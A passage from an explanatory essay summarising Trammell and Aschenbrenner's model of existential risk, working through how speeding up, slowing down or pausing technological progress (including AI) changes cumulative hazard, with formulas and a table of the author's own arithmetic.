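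In their simulation, the hazard is about 0.1% per year today and eventually declines. A sudden leap that brings technology forward by ten years removes the next ten years from the hazard curve, along with a cumulative risk of about 0.011. This raises humanity's chance of never destroying itself by about 0.7 percentage points, from roughly 65%.

The leap would increase the danger for people living through it, because they would reach the peak of the hazard sooner. The benefit is that the hazard would also start to decline sooner. If society had not yet begun to pay for safety, a brief advance followed by a return to the old path would only raise the risk. If the hazard were never going to decline, the leap would make no difference, because humanity would eventually destroy itself either way.

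Slowing down has the opposite effect. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a disaster that returns the world to its condition in 1924. The danger might be lower at first, but people would have to live through the nuclear stand-offs of the past century again.

However, the benefit of the ten-year leap is small compared with plausible changes in the AI risk. Suppose there is also a one-off AI risk of 10%, separate from the hazard in the simulation. If the leap raised this risk to 11%, it would cancel the entire benefit (author's own arithmetic). The leap wouldn't raise the AI risk if AI safety advanced by ten years along with everything else. But if AI arrives ten years sooner and safety research doesn't speed up, a k of 10% implies people face a 10% risk instead of 3.7%.

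### When progress itself is dangerous

Trammell and Aschenbrenner also consider risks that come from developing new technology instead of from having it. They write the hazard as

λ(t) = cA^α Ȧ^ζ x^β

This extends their earlier hazard function by making the hazard also depend on Ȧ, the speed at which technology advances. ζ measures how strong that dependence is.

Suppose progress doubles in speed and society takes no extra precautions. The yearly hazard is then 2^ζ times as high, but each stage of technology lasts half as long, so the total risk during each stage is multiplied by 2^(ζ−1). Going faster is therefore safer if ζ is below 1 and more dangerous if ζ is above 1.

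If ζ is 1, speed does not change the total risk from new technologies. Each technology is like an experiment with its own chance of disaster, and ten experiments carry the same total risk whether people run them in one year or over ten. Trammell and Aschenbrenner note that Jones's model of AI risk works this way. The equivalent in Binder's model is k = 0, where delaying AI does not make it safer. Even a small yearly hazard is then a reason to go ahead.

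Running experiments at the same time could be more dangerous than running them one after another if accidents in one make another harder to control, or if researchers have no time to learn from the first before starting the second. For example, ζ would be above 1 if AI companies raced to release systems before they understood the previous ones. But people could also learn faster by comparing several experiments at once, and the formula alone doesn't determine which effect is stronger.

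A society that responds to danger by spending more on safety can make faster progress less risky. Once it has begun giving up consumption for safety, a brief acceleration lowers the total risk as long as

ζ < 1 + β/(γ − 1)

With the simulation's values of β = 2 and γ = 1.5, the limit is 5 instead of 1. The table shows how briefly doubling the speed of progress changes the risk of getting through a stage of technology. The figures are the author's own arithmetic and ignore any change in the value of civilisation's future.

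| ζ | No change in precautions | Best response on safety |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 29% lower | 46% lower |
| 1 | Unchanged | 43% lower |
| 2 | Twice as high | 34% lower |

The last column seems too optimistic for the near future. In the simulation, society doesn't start giving up consumption for safety until about 25 years from now, so until then the limit on ζ is still 1.

The formula also assumes that one safety measure can protect against many experiments at once. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give the example of testing wastewater for new diseases, which helps however many laboratories are working on dangerous viruses. But each laboratory needs its own protective equipment, so doubling the number of laboratories doubles the cost of that equipment. They accept that their model exaggerates the savings from dealing with several dangers together, and they don't present it as a thorough study of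 transition risk.

If all the danger came from developing new technology, the safest policy would be to stop completely. Slowing down might not help, because people would still go through every dangerous stage. But stopping wouldn't remove existing nuclear weapons. A world that gave up advanced AI for good would be safer only until the crossover time. After that, it would be less likely to have survived than a world that had taken the risk and ended the nuclear hazard.
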